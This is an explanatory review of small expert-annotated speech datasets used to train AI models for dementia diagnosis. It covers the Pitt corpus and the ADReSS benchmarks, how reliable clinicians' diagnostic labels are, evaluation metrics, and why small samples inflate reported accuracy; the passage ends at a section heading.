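# Small expert-annotated speech datasets in AI diagnosis: how reliable are the models trained on them?

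## What are clinical speech datasets, and how does a model learn a diagnosis from them?

A clinical speech dataset is a collection of recordings labeled with each speaker's medical diagnosis. Researchers train computer models on these recordings to predict the diagnosis of new speakers. The approach relies on changes that many illnesses cause in speech. Parkinson's disease disturbs the muscles that produce speech, and depression can make a voice quiet and monotonous. Dementia, a decline in memory and thinking that takes away a person's independence, also affects word choice. People with Alzheimer's disease, its most common cause, often struggle to find a word and settle for a vaguer one. Speech is attractive for screening because recording it is cheap and painless compared with a brain scan.

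Clinical speech datasets are small. Ng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development*, note that dementia studies often use tens to hundreds of minutes of speech, far less than developers of ordinary speech recognition use. Much of the dementia research also uses the same recordings, the University of Pittsburgh's Pitt corpus. Lanzi, Saylor and colleagues, in *DementiaBank*, count more than 250 publications that use the corpus.

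### One session, two kinds of expert work

A typical session starts with the "Cookie Theft" picture, a drawing from the Boston Diagnostic Aphasia Examination, which is a test for language disorders. It shows a kitchen in which a boy on a tipping stool reaches for the cookie jar while a woman dries dishes and the sink overflows. In the protocol of Lanzi and colleagues, the examiner says, "Please tell me everything you see going on in this picture," and then stays nearly silent, nodding instead of talking. The examiner prompts again only if the person says nothing for ten seconds or stops after fewer than two utterances.

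The description lasts about a minute. In PROCESS-2, a British dataset, Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 62 seconds for people with dementia and 75 for healthy speakers. Because everyone describes the same scene, researchers can directly compare who mentions the overflowing sink, who says "thing" for "stool", and who loses track of what they were saying. But the task captures a narrow sample of speech, and Lanzi and colleagues warn that findings from this one picture may not carry over to conversation.

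A clinician supplies the diagnosis. For the Chinese dataset CogPic (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), neurologists considered each person's medical history, a physical examination, two short cognitive tests and the ability to manage daily life. They then agreed on whether the person was healthy, had Alzheimer's disease, or had mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline that leaves everyday independence largely intact.

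A transcriber types what the person said. For some of the recordings that Lanzi and colleagues collected, a trained researcher typed the words and added codes for how the person said them, and a colleague checked the transcript.

The clinician's judgment is the diagnostic label, usually a single word per recording, which the model has to predict. Researchers need these labels to train a model in the usual way and to score it. The transcriber's codes are the transcript annotation, which is optional extra input for the model.

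Papers often use "expert-annotated" without distinguishing the transcriber's codes from the clinician's diagnosis. Mehdoui, Bouzid and colleagues (2025), in *Dementia Insights*, compare expert-annotated with "raw" data, meaning transcripts with and without codes. Both versions have the same clinicians' diagnoses, so if plain transcripts work as well as coded ones, that saves the transcriber's labour but not the clinician's. The diagnosis is also less certain than the codes, according to Ng and colleagues, since clinicians vary considerably in how they diagnose MCI or depression.

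### What the transcriber's codes record

The Pitt corpus uses a format named CHAT, short for Codes for the Human Analysis of Transcripts. It is the common format of TalkBank, a large archive of recorded talk, whose dementia section is DementiaBank. MacWhinney (2026), in *Tools for Analyzing Talk*, sets out the codes. Here is an invented sentence in CHAT:

```
the boy is [/] is &-um (.) <taking the> [//] stealing the cookies from the jug [: jar] [*] and the stool +...
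```

| Code | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| `[/]` | The speaker repeats something unchanged | "is is" |
| `&-um` | A filler | "um" |
| `(.)` | A short pause | The silence after "um" |
| `< > [//]` | The speaker drops the words in angle brackets and corrects them | "taking the" gives way to "stealing the" |
| `[: jar]` | The word the speaker presumably meant | "jar" |
| `[*]` | An error | "jug" is the wrong word |
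| `+...` | The speaker trails off | The sentence about the stool never ends |

If someone deletes the codes, a plain transcript remains:

```
the boy is is um taking the stealing the cookies from the jug and the stool
```

The plain transcript still contains the doubled "is", the "um" and the odd "jug", so a model can use them. It omits the pause and the transcriber's judgement that "taking the" was a false start and "jug" a slip. Some researchers also remove fillers and repetitions, so plain transcripts vary in how much they keep. The PROCESS-2 transcripts follow no coding scheme, but people typed them by hand, and some include notes such as "(2 seconds)" for a pause.

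The codes also affect measurements computed from the transcript. CLAN, the free software that reads CHAT files, leaves out repeated and retraced words when it computes the mean length of utterance, but most of its other commands count them. Running the same analysis on a transcript without the codes gives different numbers for the same speech.

### From recording to prediction

The baseline for ADReSS, a benchmark of speech from 156 people in the Pitt corpus, shows the standard procedure. Luz, Haider and colleagues describe it in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (2020). They built it to give entrants in a research competition a modest score to beat.

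Software first cut the recordings into 4,077 stretches of speech, each no longer than ten seconds. It then turned each stretch into acoustic features, which are numbers that describe pitch, loudness, small irregularities in the vibration of the voice, and how all of these vary. The smallest general-purpose feature set has 88 numbers per stretch and the largest has 6,912. CLAN computed 34 linguistic measures from the CHAT transcripts, including mean utterance length, the share of each part of speech, and the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

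A classifier is an algorithm that then adjusts its internal settings on labelled examples until the features predict the labels as well as possible. Luz and colleagues tried five kinds. For the acoustic features, the classifier labelled each stretch of speech separately, and the person was given the most common label.

A model's score has to come from people whose recordings were not used to train it. Luz and colleagues trained on 108 people and held back 48. Within the 108, they used leave-one-subject-out cross-validation, training on 107 people and testing on the remaining one until each person had been tested. On the 48 held-out people, the baseline with linguistic measures got 75% right and the one with acoustic features got 62.5%, while chance would give 50%. The linguistic result depended on human transcribers.

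Newer systems mostly replace hand-designed measures with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers produced by a pretrained model. A model such as BERT or GPT, already trained on huge amounts of general text, converts a transcript into such a list, and texts with similar wording and content tend to get similar lists. Other pretrained models do the same for sound. For the later TAUKADIAL benchmark, Luz, De La Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2024) used a speech model named wav2vec to turn each recording into 512 numbers and fed these to a small neural network. They left wav2vec unchanged and trained only the small network on the patient data. Mehdoui and colleagues combine text embeddings from GPT with sound embeddings in one classifier. Nobody can say what a given number in an embedding stands for, so a doctor cannot check whether it has anything to do with the illness.

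An internal test uses held-out recordings from the same dataset. An external test uses a dataset that other people collected, with different microphones and patients, and it comes much closer to clinical use. Even in an internal test, no speaker should appear in both the training and test data. Wu and colleagues recorded each person describing three pictures, and they put all three recordings in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a classifier could score well by matching a voice to one from the training data.

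### How researchers score a model

The precision and recall figures that Luz and colleagues published for the linguistic baseline on ADReSS correspond to these counts for the 48 held-out people:

| | Model's verdict: Alzheimer's | Model's verdict: healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people with Alzheimer's | 15 | 9 |
| 24 healthy people | 3 | 21 |

Such a table is called a confusion matrix, and nearly every score in this field comes from one. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of patients the model detects (here 15/24, or 0.625). Specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly labels healthy (21/24, or 0.875). Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct (15/18, or 0.83).

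The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 0.71 for the Alzheimer's group and 0.78 for the healthy group. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores, here 0.75, while weighted F1 gives larger groups more weight.

Unweighted average recall (UAR) is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, again 0.75. It equals the accuracy (36 right out of 48) only because the two groups are the same size. High accuracy means little when one group is much larger than the other. In a dataset with 90 healthy people and 10 patients, a model that labels everybody healthy has an accuracy of 90% but a UAR of 0.5, which is chance level.

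Precision depends on how common the disease is, so it can be much lower in screening than on ADReSS, where half the participants are patients. Suppose a clinic used this baseline on 1,000 people, 50 of whom have the disease, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The model would detect about 31 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 119 of the 950 healthy people. Precision would fall from 0.83 to roughly 0.2.

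Most classifiers output a score, and the researcher chooses the threshold above which a score means "ill". A lower threshold detects more patients but raises more false alarms. The confusion matrix describes a classifier at one threshold, while the area under the curve (AUC) summarises its performance across all thresholds. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

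AUC scores tend to look better than scores on other metrics. On CogPic's three groups, one of the text models that Wu and colleagues tested had an AUC of 76% (averaged over the groups) and a macro-F1 of 54%. People often misjudge progress by comparing the AUC from one paper with the F1 from another.

### The main datasets

The counts below for the Pitt corpus, the benchmarks drawn from it, and the separate Lu corpus come from *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* by Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026). The size of the Delaware corpus, which is still growing, comes from Lanzi, in *DementiaBank English Protocol*. The other figures come from the datasets' creators.

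| Dataset | Year | Language | Setting | Size by diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt | Recorded 1983–1988 | English | University research clinic | 552 recordings: 309 dementia, 243 control |
| ADReSS | 2020 | English | Selection from Pitt | 156 people, one recording each: 78 Alzheimer's, 78 control |
| ADReSSo | 2021 | English | Selection from Pitt | 237 recordings: 122 Alzheimer's, 115 control |
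| ADReSS-M | 2023 | English, Greek | English part from Pitt | The 237 ADReSSo recordings, plus Greek ones |
| Lu | Undated | English | Separate from Pitt | 56 recordings: 27 Alzheimer's, 29 control |
| Delaware | 2023, ongoing | English | In person or by video call | 483 people: 184 MCI, 299 control |
| TAUKADIAL | 2024 | English, Mandarin | Video call (US), hospital study (Taiwan) | 169 people, 507 recordings; training part: 74 people with MCI, 55 control |
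| PROCESS-2 | 2026 | British English | Remote, on people's own devices | 400 people: 50 dementia, 150 MCI, 200 control |
| CogPic | 2026 | Mandarin | Tablet, with video | 574 people: 140 Alzheimer's, 256 MCI, 178 control |

These datasets contain less speech than their numbers of participants suggest. *A longitudinal multi-modal dataset for dementia monitoring and diagnosis* (Gkoumas, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average length of an ADReSS recording as 1.2 minutes, which makes about three hours for the whole benchmark. TAUKADIAL has 528 minutes, or just under nine hours. PROCESS-2 has about 21 hours, but participants describe a picture in only one of its three tasks. In the other two, they list animals or words that begin with P.

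Papers give different sizes for the Pitt corpus, partly because some count people and others count recordings. Lanzi and colleagues count 397 people: 208 with dementia, 104 healthy and 85 with an unknown diagnosis. Mehdoui and colleagues include only people who described the Cookie Theft picture, and count 309 recordings from 194 people with dementia and 243 from 99 controls. *A 60-second interpretable voice model for early dementia screening* reports the same total of 552 recordings, but from 266 people. These minor differences matter less than the repetition of speakers, who appear about twice on average because people came back for yearly visits, up to five in all.

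The corpus's volunteers also did tests of word fluency, story recall and sentence repetition, but almost no healthy controls took those, so only the Cookie Theft task allows a comparison between the groups. *The Optimization of a Natural Language Processing Approach for the Automatic Detection* reports that the corpus's data sheet lists 244 samples of probable Alzheimer's disease and 87 of possible Alzheimer's, along with some vascular dementia and some MCI. Many papers nevertheless call this whole mixed group "AD". *Beyond Individual Features* gives a mean age of 71 years for the dementia recordings and 64 for the controls, so a model could use signs of age in the voice to tell the groups apart.

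ADReSS was designed to address such problems. Luz and colleagues took one recording per person, matched the groups for age and sex, reduced the background noise and supplied CHAT transcripts. *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2021) describes ADReSSo, a larger selection released without transcripts. Entrants had to work from the audio, which also includes the interviewer's speech. ADReSS-M reuses the ADReSSo recordings without noise reduction, and its organisers had entrants train their models on English and test them on Greek.

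The English benchmarks are therefore overlapping subsets of one set of recordings. No one has counted more than 104 healthy controls in the Pitt corpus. ADReSS uses 78 controls and ADReSSo has 115 control recordings, so the two almost certainly share many speakers. Gkoumas and colleagues describe ADReSSo as having one sample per person, but that would require 115 controls, 11 more than the highest count for the corpus. Either some speakers appear twice or one of the counts is wrong. In either case, testing a model on ADReSSo after training it on ADReSS is not an external test.

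Lu, PROCESS-2, CogPic, Delaware and TAUKADIAL are independent of Pitt. But Delaware and TAUKADIAL are not independent of each other, because the English half of TAUKADIAL comes from the University of Delaware's project.

### Why the datasets stay small

Many well-known collections have fewer than 300 participants, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of enrolling frail older people and the cost of specialist assessment. The Delaware corpus had 53 participants when Lanzi and colleagues first described it, and took several more years to reach its present 483. Each volunteer attended a session of about 90 minutes, and a neuropsychologist decided who had MCI. Strict entry rules shrink the pool further. CogPic excluded people with a past stroke, major depression or medication that affects thinking, all of which are common in old age.

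Privacy limits what speech data researchers may share. A voice can identify a person, and people describing their lives mention names and places. Gkoumas and colleagues recorded 22 people in their homes over many weeks, but their ethics rules forbid publishing the raw data, and outsiders can get it only under a confidentiality agreement. DementiaBank asks researchers to register and wait for approval. Pahar and colleagues list structured-interview studies with more than 1,000 participants, including the Framingham voice study, but note that sharing restrictions keep them from serving as common benchmarks. The datasets researchers usually use are therefore small partly because access to larger ones is restricted.

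CHAT annotation also takes trained people a long time, and Mehdoui and colleagues argue that relying on linguists and speech therapists makes it impractical at scale. Gkoumas and colleagues had only 51 of their sessions transcribed, from 8 of the 22 participants.

Still, annotation is probably not the main bottleneck. ADReSSo did without transcripts but has only 237 recordings, because the organisers had to choose from patients whom Pittsburgh's clinicians had diagnosed in the 1980s. Wu and colleagues used speech recognition software to transcribe CogPic, but they still needed neurologists to assess all 574 participants. Cheaper transcription lowers the cost of using each recording, but every additional patient still needs a diagnosis.

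## How reliable are the experts' diagnoses that the models learn from?

In Alzheimer's disease, two abnormal proteins, amyloid and tau, build up in the brain. For most of the history of the diagnosis, only an autopsy could show them, so clinicians had to infer the disease from its symptoms. Most diagnostic labels in speech datasets are inferences like this, and some are wrong.

### How clinicians made the labels

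*The Natural History of Alzheimer's Disease* (Becker, Boller and colleagues, 1994) describes the research programme that produced the Pitt corpus. The programme enrolled 204 people diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease and 102 healthy controls. Everyone had a neurological examination, a psychiatric interview, blood tests and a brain scan. Patients needed a history of progressive decline and an abnormal result on a mental status examination. When the programme began in 1983, the standard criteria for Alzheimer's disease did not exist yet, so the team relied mainly on clinical history. Those criteria, published a year later, call a case "probable" if its course is typical and nothing else explains it, and "possible" if the course is unusual or another illness could contribute. A "definite" case needs evidence from brain tissue.

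The team later checked its diagnoses. After up to five years of follow-up, it withdrew the Alzheimer's diagnosis from 16 of the 204 patients, including seven with signs of vascular disease and three with depression. Of the 188 who remained, 50 had an autopsy, which confirmed Alzheimer's disease in 43. Four of the other seven had rarer conditions such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, and three had no distinctive abnormality. The original diagnosis was right in 86% of the autopsied cases, or 91.4% by the team's count when it included follow-up. If the diagnosis was also right for 86% of the 138 patients without an autopsy, about 19 of them had something other than Alzheimer's.

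That is a good record for the field. *From clinical judgment to biology* puts the historical accuracy of clinical diagnosis at around 70%, even in specialised centres. According to *Diagnostic accuracy of plasma p‐tau217/Aβ42 for Alzheimer's disease*, specialty clinics misdiagnose Alzheimer's in 20% to 35% of cases when they have no biomarkers (measurements of amyloid or tau in blood, spinal fluid or brain scans). In primary care, the misdiagnosis rate is above 50%.

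These mistakes matter less for a model that detects dementia than for one that identifies its cause. A patient with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease still has dementia, and only four of the 204 Pittsburgh patients turned out to have depression or no dementia. The final patient group also scored far lower than the controls on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test of memory, orientation and language, with an average of 18.4 points out of 30 compared with 29.1. The Pitt corpus therefore probably labels nearly everyone correctly as having dementia or being healthy, but the cause of the dementia is much less certain.

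This uncertainty also affects ADReSSo. Lima, Capstick and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment* that its Alzheimer's label is a clinical diagnosis not confirmed by fluid or imaging tests, so the group probably includes people with other dementias. A high score on ADReSSo is evidence that a model can recognise dementia, but not that it can tell Alzheimer's disease from vascular dementia, because the dataset doesn't test that distinction.

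Labels can also change meaning between datasets. Lima and colleagues tested their ADReSSo-trained model on 22 retirement-home residents. None had a dementia diagnosis, and the researchers used an MMSE cutoff to decide who was impaired. Specificity fell from 83% to 53%. The residents differed from the training speakers in setting and partly in language, but the labels also differed, because the model had been trained to predict a diagnosis rather than a low MMSE score.

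For PROCESS-2, British clinicians made the diagnoses following national guidelines, usually with cognitive tests, blood tests and a brain scan. Pahar and colleagues report that these clinicians never saw the speech models' output, so the models could not have influenced the diagnoses used to evaluate them. The controls were assessed less thoroughly. They were volunteers, and only 24 of the 200 have an MMSE score, so some may have an undetected early impairment.

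### What a wrong label does to a score

Suppose a model is truly right with probability a, labels are wrong with probability e, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. With two classes, the model's verdict matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a model's true accuracy a is 0.9 and the label error rate e is 0.1, its measured accuracy is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Even a perfect model would score only 90% against these labels. Random label errors also shrink the gap between two models by a factor of 1 − 2e, so a true lead of five points is measured as four.

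Errors in the experts' diagnoses make very high scores suspicious. If a tenth of the labels are wrong and a model still scores 95%, it may have been lucky on a small test set, or it may be making the same mistakes as the clinicians. The second is quite plausible, since mildly affected people are hard for both to classify. If the clinicians and the model each misclassify ten people out of 100, the model's true accuracy is 90%. Its measured accuracy is 80% if the errors fall on different people, and 100% if they fall on the same ten.

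Missed early cases among the controls can do more damage. In a hypothetical group of 200 people, 80 are clearly ill, 20 are in an early stage and 100 are healthy, but the clinic labels all 20 early cases as healthy. A model that detects only the clear cases matches every label and scores 100% accuracy. A better model that also detects the early cases scores 90%, because the 20 extra detections count as false alarms. The wrong labels also affect training. If people who pause slightly too often are labelled "healthy", the classifier learns to treat such pausing as healthy. Adding more data with the same mistake won't correct this, and an internal test won't reveal it.

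There is some evidence that such hidden cases exist and affect speech. *Multi‐day at‐home assessments of speech acoustics in Dutch cognitively normal adults* covers 50 people from clinical cohorts in Amsterdam, 23 of whom had abnormal amyloid despite normal cognition. In a repeated picture description task, these 23 paused more per word than the others. They did not have dementia, and many may never develop it, so "cognitively normal" is a correct label for them, but it is unsuitable for training a model to find Alzheimer's disease early. In Pittsburgh, only one of the 102 controls is known to have developed dementia later, five years after joining.

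### How often clinicians disagree

Without autopsies, researchers can at least ask whether two clinicians give the same person the same diagnosis. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected from chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Lopez, Swihart and colleagues (1990), in *Reliability of NINCDS-ADRDA clinical criteria for the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease*, gave two neurologists and two psychiatrists the records of 40 people from a longitudinal study at the University of Pittsburgh, 30 of whom had dementia. All four clinicians worked from the same information and the same criteria, but kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.36 to 0.65, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

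Clinicians disagree most about milder and less typical cases. In *Cross–national interrater agreement on the clinical diagnostic criteria for dementia*, Baldereschi, Amato and colleagues had 14 clinicians from six countries assess 51 patients. Kappa was 0.67 for dementia but only 0.10 for cognitive impairment without dementia. It was 0.58 for probable Alzheimer's and 0.12 for possible Alzheimer's, but rose to 0.72 when the researchers merged the two. The clinicians agreed more on whether a patient had Alzheimer's than on how certain the diagnosis was. This supports pooling the probable and possible cases in the Pitt corpus, as many speech papers do.

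More recent work has the same pattern. In *Evaluation of a research diagnostic algorithm for DSM-5 neurocognitive disorders*, a neurologist and a psychiatrist reviewed 29 cases. Their agreement was higher for dementia (kappa 0.79) than for mild cognitive disorders (kappa 0.47), though with so few cases the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73.

Kappa gives a rough estimate of the label error rate, e. If half the people have the condition and two clinicians err independently at the same rate, then κ = (1 − 2e)². The table shows the error rate this formula gives for three of the kappas above, and how a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score against labels with that error rate.

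| Diagnosis | Kappa | Implied label error | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 0.79 | 6% | 86% |
| Mild cognitive disorder | 0.47 | 16% | 77% |
| Impairment without dementia | 0.10 | 34% | 63% |

These assumptions are crude, because clinicians trained in the same tradition may share mistakes, which kappa cannot detect, and because many datasets use a consensus of several experts, which should be more reliable than one expert's diagnosis. Alkhodair, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *High inter-rater reliability in consensus diagnoses and overall assessment*, found 88% agreement and a kappa of 0.835 when outside reviewers checked consensus diagnoses for 42 people. But the reviewers knew the original diagnosis and only had to say whether they agreed, which is much easier than diagnosing someone from scratch. In a harder test, the experts in *Incidence of dementia among individuals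 70 years and older in Norway* independently classified 55 cases chosen for being complicated. Their kappa was 0.67 overall and 0.75 for dementia.

### Why mild cognitive impairment is the hardest label

MCI lies between normal ageing and dementia, so clinicians have to draw two boundaries on a continuum. One depends on how much decline is abnormal for the person's age, and the other on whether the person still manages everyday life. Normal ageing and dementia each have only one such boundary.

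Research groups also define MCI differently, so the same person could be a patient in one dataset and a control in another. In *Anemia and Blood Biomarkers of Alzheimer Disease in Dementia Development*, a person without dementia has MCI if they largely manage daily life but score at least 1.5 standard deviations below the average for their age in at least one area of cognition. In *Serum ergothioneine and risk of dementia in a general older Japanese population*, a concern raised by a relative or a local doctor can be enough.

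Some healthy people will meet the first definition's test criterion by chance, even though the definition looks objective. About 7% of a normally distributed population scores more than 1.5 standard deviations below the mean on any one test. With five unrelated tests, about 29% would score that low on at least one. Real cognitive scores are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but still above 7%.

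On PROCESS-2, the best three-way model recognised 30 of 40 healthy people in the test set, 6 of 10 with dementia and only 16 of 30 with MCI. It classified seven of the other 14 people with MCI as healthy and seven as having dementia. The patients in PROCESS-2 are less impaired than those in Pittsburgh, with average MMSE scores of 24.2 for dementia and 26.7 for MCI. In some of the 14 MCI errors, the model may have been right and the label wrong, but we can't identify those cases from the scores alone.

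### Can test scores provide better labels?

One response is to replace doubtful diagnoses with measured performance on cognitive tests. The Sheffield group behind PROCESS-2 tried this in *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, October 2026). They trained on data from 720 people who had answered 14 spoken questions on a website and taken eight tests of memory, attention and executive function (skills such as planning). All but 36 were recruited outside clinical services, mainly through volunteer registries and social media, and had reported their own diagnoses. The paper gives the share of impaired participants recruited through clinics as about 80% in its text but 23% (27 of 115) in its table.

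The most successful scheme used the memory score. Pahar and colleagues took the mean and standard deviation of the healthy group and relabelled the participants as follows:

- Dementia: at least 2.5 standard deviations below the healthy mean
- MCI: at least 1.5 but less than 2.5 standard deviations below
- Healthy: anything higher

If someone had a score from the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a 30-point screening test, that score took priority. A score of 17 or less meant dementia, 18 to 25 meant MCI, and anything higher meant healthy. The formula does not adjust for age, so a healthy 85-year-old is more likely to be labeled impaired than a healthy 60-year-old. Becker and colleagues had adjusted their Pittsburgh test scores for age, sex and education.

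The researchers then trained language models on automatic transcripts, once with the original labels and once with the new ones. They tested both versions on 150 other people whom clinicians had diagnosed. The best-known result comes from a single question, where the F1 score for separating impaired from healthy people rose from 0.70 to 0.83. Across all tasks, the average gain was 0.083, or 0.069 with three classes. F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on the Pitt corpus and from 0.81 to 0.86 on ADReSS. On PROCESS-2, the average gain was 0.093.

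Pahar and colleagues left the 150 test diagnoses unchanged, so the higher score shows that the new training labels helped models reproduce clinicians' judgements. If they had also relabelled those people, a higher score might only have meant that memory-test categories are easier to predict from speech than diagnoses are. The result also depended on the cognitive test used. Relabelling by attention scores, with thresholds from an outside study, lowered F1 by 0.10 on both Pitt and ADReSS.

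It is harder to tell whether the new labels are closer to the truth. The spoken questions include memory tests, so someone who does badly on the memory score will probably also give poor answers in the recording. Clinicians also use memory tests, so the labels, the speech and the test diagnoses all partly measure memory, and the models may have improved by relying more on signs of poor memory. The single-question gain of 0.13 is probably the most affected, because the largest improvements came on memory questions.

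The Pitt and ADReSS recordings contain only picture descriptions, and Pahar and colleagues trained on picture descriptions alone for this comparison. The gain on these datasets was about half as large, which suggests that shared memory content explains some but not all of the improvement. Still, the three datasets provide limited external evidence. ADReSS overlaps with Pitt, and a gain of 0.05 on its 48 test cases amounts to two or three people. PROCESS-2 used the same website as the training data.

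Much of the improvement also came from the MoCA. Only 109 of the 720 participants had a MoCA score, but relabelling with it raised F1 by an average of 0.094 over relabelling without it, which is more than the best scheme's average gain over the original labels. The improvement may owe less to the new test battery than to a screening test that many clinicians already use. The relabelling also gave usable labels to 140 people whose diagnoses had been unconfirmed, so some of the gain may come from extra training examples.

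Test scores and diagnoses are not interchangeable. *Effectiveness and utilization of a cognitive screening program for primary geriatric care* compared categories from a cognitive screening programme with physicians' recorded diagnoses. The two agreed for 69% of patients, with a kappa of 0.384, which rose to 0.577 when the researchers merged MCI and dementia into one category. A low score can reflect poor schooling, depression or a bad night's sleep, and clinicians are expected to notice when it does.

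### Speech studies with biological evidence

Biomarkers provide a label that doesn't depend on a clinician's opinion or a memory test, but few speech studies have them. For *Detecting CSF-validated Alzheimer's disease from spontaneous speech in German*, Wiechmann, Kerz and colleagues (2026) recorded Cookie Theft descriptions from 22 patients whose diagnoses drew on spinal-fluid measurements. Fifteen had MCI and three had dementia, so this group was harder to classify than Pittsburgh's. Four of the five classifiers were about 91% accurate at distinguishing the patients from 22 healthy controls of similar age, sex and education.

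That figure calls for caution. With 44 people, each person accounts for more than two percentage points. The researchers chose seven of 32 language measures by pooling results from all five rounds of cross-validation, so data from the people in each test round had also influenced which measures were chosen. They also report no biomarkers for the controls, some of whom may have had the early disease.

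König, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminating AD Biomarker Groups Based on a Digital Speech Biomarker for Cognition*, ran a more demanding test on 241 Swedish primary-care patients with spinal-fluid results. All had cognitive complaints or MCI, so the comparison group consisted of patients with similar concerns rather than healthy volunteers. The researchers set the threshold beforehand on a separate group. Their speech score identified abnormal tau with 71% accuracy and an AUC of 0.79, and abnormal amyloid with 69% accuracy and an AUC of 0.74.

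Several of the study's authors work for the company that makes the score. The patients with Alzheimer's pathology were about six years older than the others, which could have raised the score's accuracy. The recordings came from verbal fluency and word-list learning tasks, so the score partly reflects performance on a memory test. Even with those advantages, accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower than in the German study.

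## Why do small datasets make models look more accurate than they are?

Published studies of dementia and speech tend to report lower accuracy when their datasets are larger, even though a model trained on more examples should do better, or at least no worse.

### The pattern in 77 publications

Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2022), in *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*, combined three systematic reviews that together cover 77 publications. They extracted 59 classifiers that separate healthy controls from people with Alzheimer's disease or another cognitive impairment. If a publication tested several models, they took the best one. They then fitted a line to the results:

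accuracy = 1.02 − 0.04 × log(sample size) − 0.09 (only if the patients have an impairment other than Alzheimer's)

The paper does not give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, the usual default in statistical software, the line predicts 88% accuracy for an Alzheimer's study with 30 people, 84% with 100 and 77% with 500. A slope this steep would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. But that calculation treats the 59 classifiers as independent, and many dementia studies use the same Pittsburgh recordings, so the real uncertainty is larger.

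Berisha and colleagues blame overfitting and publication bias. A model overfits when it learns quirks of its dataset that don't recur in other people. Publication bias means that high scores are more likely to be published than low ones.

Large studies may instead report lower accuracy because they recruit from several clinics and include milder or less typical patients, which makes the task harder. The regression partly controls for this with a separate term for impairments other than Alzheimer's, but it doesn't account for how ill the patients were or where they came from.

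Researchers can decide between these explanations by varying the number of people while keeping the population the same. Ghasemzadeh, Hillman and Mehta (2023) did this in *Toward Generalizable Machine Learning Models in Speech, Language, and Hearing Sciences*, using recordings of women with a voice disorder linked to vocal strain and women with healthy voices. They repeatedly drew random groups of 25 to 125 pairs. As the groups grew, accuracy fell when they chose the model's features on the same cases that produced its score, but rose, as theory predicts, when they scored the model on separate cases.

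The mix of patients was the same throughout, so flawed testing alone can make reported accuracy fall as datasets grow. Harder cases may still explain part of the decline in dementia research.

### More features than speakers

*Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality* (Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues, 2021) uses a hypothetical speech study to explain the underlying problem. If the diagnosis depends only on how varied a person's vocabulary is, a few dozen speakers cover the range from low to high quite well. If it also depends on the share of words that carry content, the researchers need speakers with every combination of the two.

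Even if every feature is only "low" or "high", each new feature doubles the number of possible combinations. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 156 speakers leaves at least 868 of them empty. This rapid growth of empty space is called the curse of dimensionality. Berisha and colleagues call the empty regions blind spots. Two classifiers can agree on every speaker in the dataset but disagree about most people in a blind spot, and nothing in the data shows which is right.

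With enough features, a classifier can also separate people whose labels and measurements are random. If two people have one measurement each, some threshold puts them on different sides unless the measurements are identical. With two measurements per person, a straight line can divide three people into any two groups, as long as their data points don't all lie on one line. In general, n − 1 features are enough to divide n people this way.

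With 155 random features, a model could classify all 156 speakers in ADReSS correctly, and with only 77 it could do so half the time. ComParE, one of the standard acoustic feature sets in the ADReSS baseline, has 6,373 features.

A perfect score on the training data is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything about an illness. A classifier built from noise would be right about half the time on new people. A large, clean test would show this, but tests in this field are often neither large nor clean.

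### Luck in a small test set

If a model classifies 41 of the 48 people in the ADReSS test set correctly, its accuracy is 85%, but another 48 people from the same population would probably give a different figure. For a model with true accuracy p and a test set of n people, the standard error (the typical size of this variation) is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true accuracy. For 41 correct out of 48, it runs from about 73% to 93%. The table shows how slowly the interval narrows as the test set grows.

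| People in the test set | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 (85%) | 64–95% |
| 48 | 41 (85%) | 73–93% |
| 100 | 85 (85%) | 77–91% |
| 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 83–87% |

Halving the width takes about four times as many people.

Accuracy on real data varies about as much as the formula suggests. Berisha and colleagues (2021) describe a study that tried to recognise depression from brain scans, using many test sets of different sizes. Accuracy ranged from 35% to 95% with 20 people per test set, and from 51% to 79% with 100. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* separates the effects of training-set and test-set size, and attributes the misleading scores mainly to small test sets.

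The best evidence on dataset size for speech comes from the company Ellipsis Health, which had more than 65,000 labelled data points for predicting depression risk. In *Toward Corpus Size Requirements for Training and Evaluating Depression Risk Models*, Rutowski, Harati and colleagues (2025) trained and tested models on subsets of this data of many sizes. Scores on test sets below 1,000 samples were noisy, however much training data the model had. Stable results also required at least 2,000 training samples. This held for models that used the words and for models that used the sound. Rutowski and colleagues warn that no single study can set exact requirements, but ADReSS, with 108 people for training and 48 for testing, is far below both figures.

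A model's score on a small test set is as likely to be too low by chance as too high, but reported scores become biased upward when researchers select the high ones.

### Picking the best of many models

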